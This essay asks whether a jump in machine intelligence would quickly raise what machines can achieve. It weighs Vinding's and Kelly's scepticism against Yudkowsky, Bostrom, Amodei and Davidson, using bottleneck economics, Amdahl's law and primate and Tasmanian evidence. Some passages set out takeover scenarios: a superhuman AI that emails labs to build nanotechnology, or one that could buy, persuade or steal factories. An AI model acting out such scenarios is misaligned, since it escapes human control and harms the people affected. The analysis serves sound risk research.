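# Why intelligence alone does not achieve goals: tools, materials, energy, time and luck

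## The claim that intelligence is necessary but not enough

In the debate over how artificial intelligence (AI) will change the world, some people argue that intelligence is necessary but not enough to achieve goals. They accept that nobody builds a bridge or develops a vaccine without thinking, but say that these also take equipment, materials, energy, time and luck. They conclude that a sudden rise in machines' intelligence would not quickly increase what machines can do. Their opponents reply that people found the materials and invented the equipment by thinking, and that a much better thinker would soon get whatever else it needed.

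The philosopher Magnus Vinding uses lions to illustrate the position in *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”*, a 2017 blog post. He was responding to a published conversation between Tobias Baumann and Lukas Gloor, two other writers on AI risk, which began with the sentence "Intelligence is the only advantage we have over lions." Vinding objected that a competent head on a body without arms or legs could not escape a lion, and could only wish for the useful things it lacked. Humans have the advantage, according to Vinding, because of their bodies (upright walking, vocal cords, skilled hands and a brain that can absorb culture) and the tools they have developed over time. Even with these, he holds that the advantage is mostly that humans do not have to go near lions.

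The example shows that a mind can be helpless without the means to act, but it takes away every means at once and leaves no time to find new ones. With a pair of hands and a week's warning, the same head might dig a pit or build a fence. Most of the disagreement is about how much a very able mind could do with a few means and a little time.

### Two senses of the word

This debate is difficult partly because "intelligence" has two meanings. One is cognitive ability (the capacity to learn, reason, plan and predict), apart from the means to act. The other is goal-achieving ability, or how well an agent can bring about a wide range of outcomes with everything available to it. An engineer whose workshop burns down keeps her cognitive ability but loses much of her goal-achieving ability.

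An argument that uses "intelligence" for both cognitive ability and the ability to achieve goals can shift unnoticed from the first meaning to the second. One example is the argument that humans dominate lions because humans are more intelligent, that AI will be more intelligent than humans, and that AI will therefore dominate humans as humans dominate lions. If "intelligent" means cognitively able, the claim about AI may well come true, since it concerns only how well a machine reasons and plans. But then the claim about lions is incomplete, because it leaves out spears, fences and rifles. If "intelligent" means able to achieve goals, the claim about lions is true almost by definition, but the claim about AI assumes the disputed point that the better reasoner will also have the better equipment. The conclusion could still be true, but it needs a further argument that thinking better leads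 to being better equipped.

Jebari and Lundborg (2018) make the same distinction in *The intelligence explosion revisited*. They use "intelligence" for an individual's cognitive capacity and "techne" for a more general ability to solve problems, for instance with technological artifacts. They observe that human intelligence has changed little over historical time, while human techne has improved considerably, and that techne varies more from person to person. They infer that if machines overtake humans in techne, the transition will probably be prolonged rather than explosive, presumably because a machine would have to improve a great deal to get from the level of the least capable people to that of the most capable. This inference is weaker than the distinction it starts from, because a wide range takes long to cross only if machines improve slowly, and the two camps disagree about how fast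 they would improve.

### What counts as a tool

Vinding uses the word "tool" far more broadly than most people do. Apps, hands, brains and cognitive abilities, including those of software, all count as tools, and so does a sentence that people say to themselves to get through a difficult moment. RNA is a tool that built another tool, DNA, which in turn built many different brain structures that are also tools. Vinding describes this as "tools all the way down", with no special ingredient called intelligence among them. The ability to achieve goals comes from the whole collection. Vinding grants that people need the brain, but calls it an "insufficient subset" of what they need for almost any purpose.

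Differences in intelligence between people plainly matter in many contexts, and Vinding does not deny this, but suggests that world economic output is a far better measure of what a randomly chosen person can achieve than that person's IQ. This seems fair as a description, since a person of ordinary ability can now cross an ocean in an afternoon, which the cleverest person alive in 1700 could not do. It is weaker as an account of causes, because developing the aircraft took a great deal of thinking. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) applies the same idea to human evolution, remarking that the human brain "does not accomplish much in isolation", and adds that none of this justifies complacency about the risks of AI.

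If everything is a tool, as the broad definition says, then it is trivially true that people do everything with tools, and someone who believes in the power of intelligence can agree without changing their view. The two sides disagree about whether one tool, the mind, determines how fast all the others improve. Vinding thinks it does not, since tools influence one another in many directions. Better materials, for example, lead to better ways of harvesting energy, which lead to better knowledge and to better materials again. The dispute is easier to state if "tool" means anything an agent uses to reach a goal, from a hammer to a language or a factory, but excludes cognitive ability. One can then ask how many more tools an agent could get by having more cognitive ability.

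### From the ultraintelligent machine to "thinkism"

The sceptics were answering an older idea. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, and held that human survival depended on building one early. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) quotes this passage and uses the term in its now usual sense of a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI improving AI, without setting a threshold for how rapid it has to be.

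Good's reasoning leaves out the step between designing a better machine and having one. For new software, that step is fairly small, since copying a program costs almost nothing and the main expense is computing time. If the improvement is a new chip, somebody has to manufacture it. Davidson and colleagues therefore distinguish feedback loops in which AI writes better AI software, designs better chips, or (with robots) builds the chip factories and produces more chips.

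How long all this might take is a separate question. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, reports how Bostrom, a philosopher, sorted the possibilities. A slow takeoff from human-level AI to radical superintelligence would last decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Other writers stretch "fast" to cover some weeks, so a serviceable definition of a fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to overwhelming superiority within minutes to weeks. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely and modelled the process as a fraction:

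rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. Bostrom expected effort to grow steeply once the AI began to contribute to its own improvement, and recalcitrance to fall or at least not to rise much. Physical inputs affect recalcitrance because the system is hard to improve where chips and electricity are hard to get, however much thought goes into it. Bostrom suspected that hardware would be among the easier things to add, because a project can buy more of it. But the equation describes growth in intelligence, and a correct forecast of rapid growth would still leave open how soon the system could build or do anything new with that intelligence.

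In *Thinkism*, an essay on his website The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly coined the title word for the belief that greater intelligence alone can solve problems. He attributed the belief to "a confusion between intelligence and work". He was responding to a scenario in which a smarter-than-human AI absorbs the internet's unused computing power within hours, then takes a few more hours to solve the problem of how artificial proteins fold. It emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories that make protein fragments. Two days later, a courier delivers a set of proteins that, when mixed together, assemble themselves into a device that can build more advanced nanotechnology, or machinery on the scale of molecules. Kelly predicts that "not much" will happen the day after such an AI appears, chiefly because thinking cannot eliminate the time that experiments take.

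The scenario involves laboratories, a courier and a two-day wait as well as thought. It assumes that existing laboratories can supply everything the plan requires and that the design works the first time. To reject it, a sceptic has to show that the physical help available to buy is not enough, or that first designs usually fail. Showing only that thinking needs physical help does not refute the scenario, because it already includes such help.

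Vinding developed the objection at greater length in the book *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016, revised 2024). In an excerpt from it, *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding (2020) describes each new technology as the product of an enormous stock of existing tools, with human ingenuity as one component that has many roles. Vinding doubts that human programmers are by far the main bottleneck in AI, meaning the input or step whose scarcity currently holds back the whole result. Even if they were, Vinding argues, and a million times as many agents suddenly set to work on better software, other bottlenecks would soon emerge, such as hardware production and energy supply, and the task would become advancing the entire economy.

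Much of the excerpt draws on the software engineer Ramez Naam, who in 2010 cited the chipmaker Intel as an existing self-improving superintelligence. Intel's engineers design chips with the help of computers. Faster chips make those computers more powerful, so they can do more of the work on the next design. This loop did not cause an intelligence explosion, and Naam observed that Intel's growth, like Google's, had slowed as the company got larger. This is decent evidence that a company can improve its own means of improvement without pulling far ahead of everyone else. It is weaker evidence about machines that replace the designers altogether, because Intel's loop always depended on hundreds of human engineers who did not get any faster.

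In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also reject fast takeoff, on somewhat different grounds, and expect transformative economic effects to take decades. They argue that better AI methods change the economy only after companies turn them into products and people adopt those products, and that each stage has its own speed limit. They present the paper as a statement of their worldview, not a point-by-point reply to believers in superintelligence.

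### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Power of Intelligence* argues the opposite view. It is hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he co-founded that works on the dangers of advanced AI. It opens five million years ago, when predators have teeth and claws and their prey have shells, horns and venom. The "Squishy Things" have none of these. They also have no hammers, anvils or mines, and their fingers are too weak to break a tree and far too big to alter DNA. Their bodies cannot produce anything like the heat needed to melt metal. An observer used to the pace of evolution would have called a technological future for them absurd, and would have expected them to need at least another ten million years to fly between continents. Yudkowsky then asks the reader to explain again why an AI could do nothing interesting over the internet unless a programmer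 built it a robot body.

The essay is partly about what counts as intelligence. Yudkowsky complains that people hear the word and think of a chess grandmaster who cannot get a date. They say that professional success takes more than intelligence, "as if charisma resided in the kidneys". In his view, charm, salesmanship and political sense also come from the brain, so clever people's failures in life prove little about what a truly general intelligence could achieve.

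Yudkowsky also argues that the tools sceptics contrast with intelligence are themselves products of intelligence. People say that intelligence is no match for a gun, "as if guns had grown ...", and ask where an AI would get money, as though the first humans had found banknotes in the forest. Humans had to invent both. He describes intelligence as a single trick, which nobody yet fully understands, that humans used to cure smallpox, build airplanes, cultivate wheat and tame fire.

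This refutes the view that an agent without tools must stay without them, but it shows much less about how quickly the agent could get them. The story starts with creatures that already have fingers and covers a very long time, so Vinding could accept every event in it and describe the same history as a slow accumulation of tools. An AI, however, would start with factories already built and laboratories that take orders by email, which the Squishy Things did not have. One speaker in the conversation about lions made roughly this point, arguing that tools amplify the advantage of being more intelligent than the competition, so a quick takeover becomes more likely as technology advances. Vinding answered that in a more advanced society the competition is also better equipped, and a newcomer would have more technology to master before it could take over.

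Yudkowsky also lists gifts that sound wrong when someone promises them all at once: a visit to Mars, a grand unified theory of physics, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers), and cures for obesity, cancer and aging. A mathematical proof requires little besides thought and computers, but a visit to Mars also requires a rocket.

*Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, later concedes that intelligence is not one simple quantity, that gains in it may not always turn directly into gains in power, and that capabilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus. But it argues that these obstacles would not conveniently stop AI close to the human range, since human intelligence has many limitations too and still put people on the moon. This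 is a sound reply to the view that bottlenecks make AI harmless, but it leaves open how fast the change would happen.

### The argument in four premises

With both sides on the table, the sceptical argument comes to this:

1. Advanced goals need tools that the agent does not yet have.
2. Building those tools takes physical inputs (equipment, materials and energy) and time, as well as thought.
3. Often an agent can find out only by trial and luck which tools will work, and what they will be good for.
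4. More cognitive ability can neither replace these inputs to any great extent nor quickly increase their supply.

Conclusion: a jump in cognitive ability does not by itself quickly produce a jump in achievement.

Yudkowsky can accept premises 1 to 3 and still reject the conclusion if premise 4 is false. The Squishy Things lacked anvils, had to make them out of something, and presumably ruined many along the way. Similarly, an AI building a new kind of chip factory would need machines it doesn't have, as well as steel, electricity and construction time, and some of its early designs would fail. But suppose a human company would take five years, and the AI, with better designs, a tighter schedule and robots that build more robots, takes five weeks. The AI has used every input on the sceptic's list, and its achievements have still jumped. An input can be necessary without being scarce, just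 as a fire needs oxygen but usually fails to light for some other reason, such as damp matches.

Premise 4 contains two claims, and the conclusion needs both. The first is that thought is a poor replacement for the other inputs. A good simulation can replace some experiments and a good design can save some steel, so the sceptic has to hold that such savings stay modest. The second is that more thought would not soon bring in more of the other inputs. Whether that is true may depend on whose supply is meant. The world's stock of factories may grow slowly while one agent's share of it grows very fast, because that agent can buy, borrow, persuade or steal. Yudkowsky's remark about money is relevant here.

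How strong premise 4 needs to be depends on what "quickly" means. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a new leading AI model takes about three months, that producing as many AI chips as already exist would take roughly a year, and that new chip factories take years to build, so they think an intelligence explosion is unlikely to be extremely sudden. But they also think these delays might shrink as AI improves the technology, and they put the chance that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50 percent, once AI has taken over the research and if nothing like regulation gets in the way. A delay of a few months would rule out a takeoff that lasts days but would have little effect on one that lasts two or three years. Vinding, who sees recent economic and hardware trends as reason to doubt that a growth explosion will happen at all, therefore needs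 a much stronger version of premise 4 than someone who only wants to rule out a takeoff within days.

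## How one scarce input can limit the others

Whether a jump in intelligence would achieve much depends on how well thought can replace the other inputs and how fast it can bring in more of them. Economists have long asked the same about workers and machines. They distinguish an essential input, without which output falls to zero, from a bottleneck, which is an input that would raise output if there were a little more of it.

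An input is a bottleneck when having more of it would increase output. Suppose a carpentry workshop receives enough timber for ten chairs a day, but its carpenters can build only four. Timber and carpenters are both essential, but only the carpenters are a bottleneck, so more timber would not produce more chairs. If the owner hires enough carpenters to build twelve chairs a day, output rises only to ten, because timber has become the bottleneck. An input can also be a bottleneck without being essential. During a power shortage, the workshop might lose half its output even though the carpenters could do all the work with hand tools.

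Factories and electricity are essential to an AI, but that does not show that adding more intelligence to the factories and electricity that already exist would achieve little.

### How easily one input replaces another

Most tasks allow some exchange between inputs. A careful carpenter wastes less timber, for example, so care can replace a certain amount of wood. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one input becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, firms use about σ percent more of it relative to the other. A common formula for output, in which σ stays the same whatever the quantities, is:

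Y = (a·I^ρ + (1 − a)·R^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Here Y is output, I is intelligence and R is all the other inputs. The weight of intelligence in the task is a, which lies between 0 and 1, and ρ is another way of expressing σ. Economists call the inputs complements when σ is below 1, which means they replace each other poorly, and substitutes when σ is above 1.

Suppose a is 0.5, R stays at 1, and intelligence (I) rises from 1 to 1,000. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and output is 1 ÷ (0.5/1,000 + 0.5), or about 2. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and output is (0.5 × √1,000 + 0.5)², or about 266. If σ is 1, then ρ is 0 and 1/ρ is undefined, but as ρ approaches 0 the formula approaches I^a·R^(1−a), which gives √1,000, or about 32.

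| σ | Output at I = 10 | I = 100 | I = 1,000 | Ceiling as I grows | Output at I = 1,000 if R = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 1.998 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | none | 0 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | none | 250 |

At σ = 1 the other inputs are essential, since output is zero without them, but more intelligence can raise output without limit. So "intelligence is not enough" does not imply that the returns to intelligence have a ceiling. The returns do diminish, because a thousand times the intelligence produces only 32 times the output, but that would still be a very large increase in what somebody can achieve.

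In this formula, an essential input puts a ceiling on output unless σ is exactly 1, but when σ is close to 1 the ceiling can be too high to matter. With equal weights, unlimited intelligence can multiply output by at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 2 when σ is 0.5, about 2.8 at 0.6, 16 at 0.8 and 512 at 0.9. A sceptic's argument therefore depends on σ being well below 1, so an estimate of its value is useful.

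Nobody seems to have measured σ for intelligence and physical inputs. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, use the same formula to combine an "intelligence" sector, whose work people or software can do remotely, with a "physical" sector. They expect σ to be low because intelligence mostly makes physical equipment less wasteful. A smarter controller in a car factory raises throughput and reduces scrap only until the machines reach their mechanical limits. They borrow 0.6, a mid-range estimate of how easily US manufacturers replace labor with capital, reasoning that labor is more like intelligence and capital more like a physical input. This is a rough stand-in, since factory workers lift and carry as well as think.

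In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones prefers a ρ of about −1 for research, which makes σ 0.5. He takes this value from an earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, in which they looked at hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found ρ below zero in all of them. But that study compared the people on research teams, so it is better evidence of how far a strong colleague makes up for a weak one than of how far a better thinker makes up for a missing microscope.

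Another difficulty is that the formula treats intelligence, I, as an amount, like tonnes of timber. Kording and Marinescu count it as effective computing power, which is at least measurable. But a thousand times as much computing does not obviously make a mind a thousand times better, and it is unclear what that would mean. Still, if σ is low, the ceiling is the same whichever unit one chooses.

### Amdahl's law

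Time can limit a project in the same way. Suppose a project takes 60 weeks of thinking and 40 weeks of waiting for experiments, and the team cannot do the thinking during the waits. If the team thinks ten times faster, the thinking takes six weeks and the project takes 46, and waiting rises from 40 to 87 percent of the total. Even if the team thinks a million times faster, the project takes slightly more than 40 weeks.

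Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and write it as:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original time that the improvement affects and s is how many times faster that part becomes. With p = 0.6 and s = 10 the speed-up is about 2.2, and however large s becomes it never exceeds 2.5. Jones points out that this is a special case of the production formula, with σ equal to 0.5. In the example, the speeds of thinking and waiting are the two inputs, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

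The law is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM who argued against building computers from many processors working side by side. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40 percent of the instructions computers executed were "housekeeping", such as managing data, and that this share had hardly changed in ten years. The housekeeping appeared to be sequential, so extra processors could not share it. Amdahl thought a specialised machine might halve it but would be very unlikely to cut it to a third, and concluded that parallel machines could run at most five to seven times as fast as sequential ones. Effort spent on parallel processing would therefore be wasted unless sequential processing improved by nearly as much.

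### The marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) applies the idea of a limiting input to AI. Amodei is chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in the technology, though the essay is more cautious than many industry forecasts. His example is an air force, which needs both planes and pilots and gains little from more pilots once it has run out of planes. He suggests asking the same about "the marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much and how soon being smarter helps with a given task.

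Amodei describes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and controlling laboratory equipment. Millions of copies run at once, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his later essay about the risks of AI, repeats this definition. He thinks it equally implausible that such a system would transform the world within days and that it would add very little.

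Amodei lists five factors that could limit what intelligence achieves. First, the outside world moves at its own speed. Cells and animals grow no faster when the experimenter is more intelligent, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Second, data may be lacking. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Third, some things are intrinsically complex. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so even an enormous increase in computing power extends predictions only slightly further ahead. Fourth, humans impose constraints, such as the legal requirements on clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits. Fifth, physical laws set limits that no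 intelligence can remove, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

This list differs somewhat from the sceptics' in having no separate entries for hardware production and energy supply, which Vinding expected to become bottlenecks. Building hardware does take time, though, so it comes under the speed of the outside world. Amodei also thinks that many of the limits are temporary and that only the physical laws are absolute. He writes that intelligence is "heavily bottlenecked" at first but increasingly gets around the other factors. For instance, researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or improve the clinical trial system.

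In biology and medicine, Amodei expects 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in the first 5 to 10 years after such AI exists. He argues that more than half of all progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique such as CRISPR gene editing, and that a much larger number of talented researchers could make these discoveries at least ten times as often. A small number of people make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of the discoveries could have come earlier. For example, biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. The successful projects were often small and poorly supported, and most of the discoveries did not depend on one another, so many teams could work at the same time.

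These are reasonable signs that ingenuity was scarce, though none is conclusive. The same people may keep making discoveries because an early success brings them money, equipment and good students. A discovery that looks 25 years late may have needed other tools that arrived in the meantime. Testing the claim properly would require counting the promising ideas that able people had early but could not make work, and hardly anyone records those.

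Amodei is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of a hundred years of progress in one, even though the first could be the faster rate. The reason is that experiments and new equipment involve unavoidable delays, and researchers have to repeat experiments a certain number of times to learn what they cannot deduce. A treatment that needs five successive six-month experiments takes two and a half years, even if the thinking is instant. But a thousand teams could develop a thousand treatments in the same time. Parallel work can therefore greatly increase the progress made in a decade without producing the first result much sooner.

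Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, a post on an economics blog, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress, because human imperfections and existing institutions and laws seem more limiting to its author than to Amodei. The post is too short to argue for this. Amodei's main evidence on the point is that regulators approved the mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months, far faster than usual, and he thinks two months would have been possible. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes a large study. If he is right, better drugs would shorten trials even under the present rules.

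### What unlimited intelligence would be worth

Jones borrows Amodei's phrase and tries to calculate these returns. He models how much faster a fixed research budget could produce progress, dividing research into tasks for people and tasks for machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. In his main example, machines account for a third of spending and σ is 0.5. If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already perform, research would go only 2.25 times as fast. It would speed up by a factor of 1.5 because the machine tasks would no longer slow it down, and by another factor of 1.5 because the money saved on machines would pay for more human work. If AI performs only half of the machine tasks and the other machines do not improve, even infinitely intelligent AI would make research only 1.44 times as fast.

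Research would go four times as fast if infinitely capable machines took over a quarter of the human tasks, and up to 225 times as fast if they took over 90 percent. A tenfold acceleration, roughly what Amodei predicts for biology, would require them to take over slightly more than half. Under these assumptions, how many tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them.

Amodei's forecast is compatible with Jones's low ceilings because Amodei assumes that AI will perform, direct or improve nearly everything biologists do, which would take it well past the halfway mark. But if AI designs an experiment and a technician still has to feed the mice, feeding them remains a human task that can delay the rest. The forecast therefore depends partly on how much laboratory work robots can do or better methods can make unnecessary.

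### Two replies to a ceiling

All these ceilings assume that something stays fixed, which in the worked example was R, the other inputs. If σ is 0.5 and intelligence is already abundant, multiplying R by ten also multiplies the ceiling by ten, from 2 to 20. Output then grows about as fast as the physical inputs do, so forecasting achievement means forecasting how quickly someone can build machines, factories and power stations.

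Capital has grown slowly in the past. Kording and Marinescu cite US statistics in which capital input grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1987 and 2024, which means it doubled about every two decades. By contrast, they say the price of AI for a given task halves roughly every six months. The comparison supports sceptics who expect capital to limit progress in the first few years after a jump in intelligence. It is less useful for later years, because the 3.4 percent rate reflects what people chose to invest and managed to build with human labor and human designs. The figure also describes a whole country, so it may not apply to a single company or AI system.

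The other reply is that someone may redesign the task so that it needs less of the scarce input. In the project with 60 weeks of thinking and 40 of waiting, suppose the faster thinkers find a way to get the same information from ten weeks of experiments. The project then takes 16 weeks, because the 40-week minimum given by Amdahl's law applies only to the original method. An elasticity estimated from existing factories also reflects the methods firms already know, and may be a poor guide to what a much better designer would come up with. Kording and Marinescu allow for this when they write that technology may gradually turn physical tasks into virtual ones, which would raise σ.

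*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported results from a computer with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. In three physics and engineering programs, between 0.4 and 0.8 percent of the work was sequential, so Amdahl's formula predicted speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200. The measured speed-ups were between 1,016 and 1,021. Gustafson explained that people usually use a bigger computer to run a bigger problem, such as a simulation with a finer grid, rather than to run the same problem faster, and that the sequential part of the program hardly grows as the problem gets bigger.

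Gustafson's users got far more done in the same time, but they did not get the original answer any sooner than Amdahl's formula allows. Likewise, if the team with the 100-week project could think ten times as fast, it could fit 600 weeks' worth of thinking around its 40 weeks of waiting and produce in 100 weeks what used to take 640. This is a large gain if the additional thinking leads to a better drug, but it does not help a patient who needs the drug this year, because the project still takes 100 weeks.

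Redesign may also fail, because no one can find a way around some waits or a substitute for some materials. Amdahl wrote that bottlenecks are hard to remove, because "if it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks", but also that computer designers had so far overcome each one in turn.

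## Human power: individual brains or accumulated tools

Humans have overcome more bottlenecks than any other species, so both sides look for support in human history. People who expect intelligence to bring machines great power often use chimpanzees instead of lions in their argument, because chimpanzees are much more closely related to humans. Sceptics attribute human power to accumulated tools and knowledge, which would support premise 1 of their argument, that advanced goals need tools the agent does not yet have.

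### A step that happens only once

Vinding calls the chimpanzee analogy deceptive. He accepts that humans, with brains about three times as large, beat chimpanzees on a wide range of mental tasks, although chimpanzees have better working memory. But in his view, modern humans also differ from chimpanzees in having symbolic language, which lets people record and improve ideas, and cumulative technology, in which each generation builds on earlier inventions. Some chimpanzees shape sticks and stones into tools, but Vinding holds that only humans improve on what their ancestors made.

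Vinding describes humanity's gains in physics and energy use as steps from zero to one. Humanity went from having no physics to being able to predict the motion of the planets, and from using no energy beyond its food to using hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. According to Vinding, later advances can refine the physics and increase energy use but cannot repeat the original leap, so the gap between AI and humans will not be like the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

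His best evidence is that the leap came long after the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees parted, among humans who presumably had much the same potential to learn science as people today. The writer David Chapman, whom a commenter quotes under the forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, goes further, saying that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. This is probably too strong, since another commenter notes that early *Homo sapiens* already depended on cooking and grinding food, skills they learned from one another. Still, a brain that stayed roughly the same cannot by itself explain such a large rise in power.

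The claim that the step happens only once gives the sceptics weaker support. A species can go from no science to some science only once, but later advances may matter just as much. People in 1517 had language, books and cumulative technology. Yet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky points out that they could not have recognised the design of a modern air conditioner as a way to cool a house, because they did not know how temperature and pressure are related. Vinding could answer that five centuries of culture produced this gap, without any change in the brain. The example still shows that very large gaps in ability can open long after the first step.

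Some primatologists also doubt that chimpanzees have no culture. Researchers have documented many customs that differ between groups of wild chimpanzees. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* describes chimpanzee researcher Christophe Boesch's complaint that his colleagues applied a double standard by demanding proof that apes acquired their customs through imitation or teaching while taking this for granted in people.

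### Children and apes on the same tests

If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, a young child should beat an ape at every kind of mental task. If humans are instead especially good at learning from others, the child should be ahead only on social tasks. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested these predictions in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* by giving the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half, who had been talking for about a year but were far from learning to read. The table shows the average share of correct responses, including results for three individual tasks.

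| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Getting a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Locating a hidden reward by its noise | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks overall, but scored about twice as high on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, and that these skills help them acquire other skills. They also mention that humans might instead specialize in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts, since the children did better than the apes on the three tasks that required a judgment about causes before acting. This general skill would be closer to the broad reasoning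 ability Yudkowsky has in mind.

But de Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008), in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, objected that the tests put the apes at a disadvantage. The children sat with a parent and heard instructions from a member of their own species, while the apes sat alone in an enclosure facing a member of another species. Herrmann and her co-authors answered that most of these differences also applied to the physical tasks, where the chimpanzees had done about as well as the children. They added that the children were shyer than the apes with unfamiliar people and objects, and that the one study comparing human and ape demonstrators had found no difference. This defence is reasonable but incomplete. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* lists studies that compared apes with children, and in all of them the apes were in cages and the children were not. It also cites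 evidence that barriers make dogs perform worse.

A later study raises more doubt about what the tests measure. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the tasks to 18 macaques and baboons, whose brains are much smaller than an ape's. The monkeys did about as well as the apes, and chimpanzees beat the macaques only in spatial understanding and tool use. Either brain size matters little for these abilities or the tasks are too easy to show the difference. If they are too easy, the tie between children and chimpanzees is also weaker evidence that they are equal in these abilities.

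The children were also toddlers, while the average chimpanzee was ten years old. A toddler who ties with a nearly grown chimpanzee will usually be far ahead as an adult. Herrmann and colleagues attribute much of this later growth in ability to culture, but the brain matures over the same years, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Social skill does not seem to be enough to produce technology either. Herrmann and colleagues note that domestic dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones, and dogs have developed no technology.

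### Losing tools without losing brains

A cleaner test would keep the brains the same and change the culture. Something like this may have happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, reports that when Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and sewn bark canoes.

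The Tasmanians' own ancestors had been better equipped. At one site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Tasmanians also seem to have replaced warm clothing with loose wallaby skins and grease, perhaps because they had used bone tools to sew the clothing. Fish bones vanish from the record too, although some archaeologists suspect that the earlier bones came from the stomachs of seals and that the Tasmanians had never fished.

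Henrich explains the losses by the number of people who could learn from one another. In his model, everyone in a group of N people tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies turn out worse than the original, but a few, through luck or experiment, turn out better. The average skill then changes in each generation by:

change = β × (0.577 + ln N) − α

Here α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β is how much the copies vary. Skills that are harder to learn have a larger α. A larger group is more likely to include someone who beats the master. If β is 1, a skill with an α of 4 survives in any group of at least 31 people, while one with an α of 6 needs about 230. Therefore, when a population shrinks or loses contact with its neighbors, it can keep its simple skills and gradually lose the difficult ones, even though nobody has become less intelligent.

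The published criticisms concern both the model and the facts. Krist Vaesen (2012) gave the model more cautious assumptions in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* and found that it largely held up. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) showed in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* that population matters much less under a different definition of complexity, and that the existing evidence is not enough to decide which definition is right. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) rejected the population theory altogether in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. According to Leiden University's summary of their work (2016), the Tasmanian record does not fit the models' predictions, and nobody yet has a satisfying explanation of how complex culture arose. Another objection is that the Tasmanians lost only simple bone tools and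 went on to make more complex things, such as canoes.

*Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), by the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Rob Boyd, compares the fishing equipment of ten Pacific island groups around the time of European contact. Kline and Boyd counted the tools and their working parts. In an example given by the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef counts as one part and a baited bamboo crab trap as 16. Larger populations, such as Hawaii's 275,000 people, had more kinds of tools and more complicated ones.

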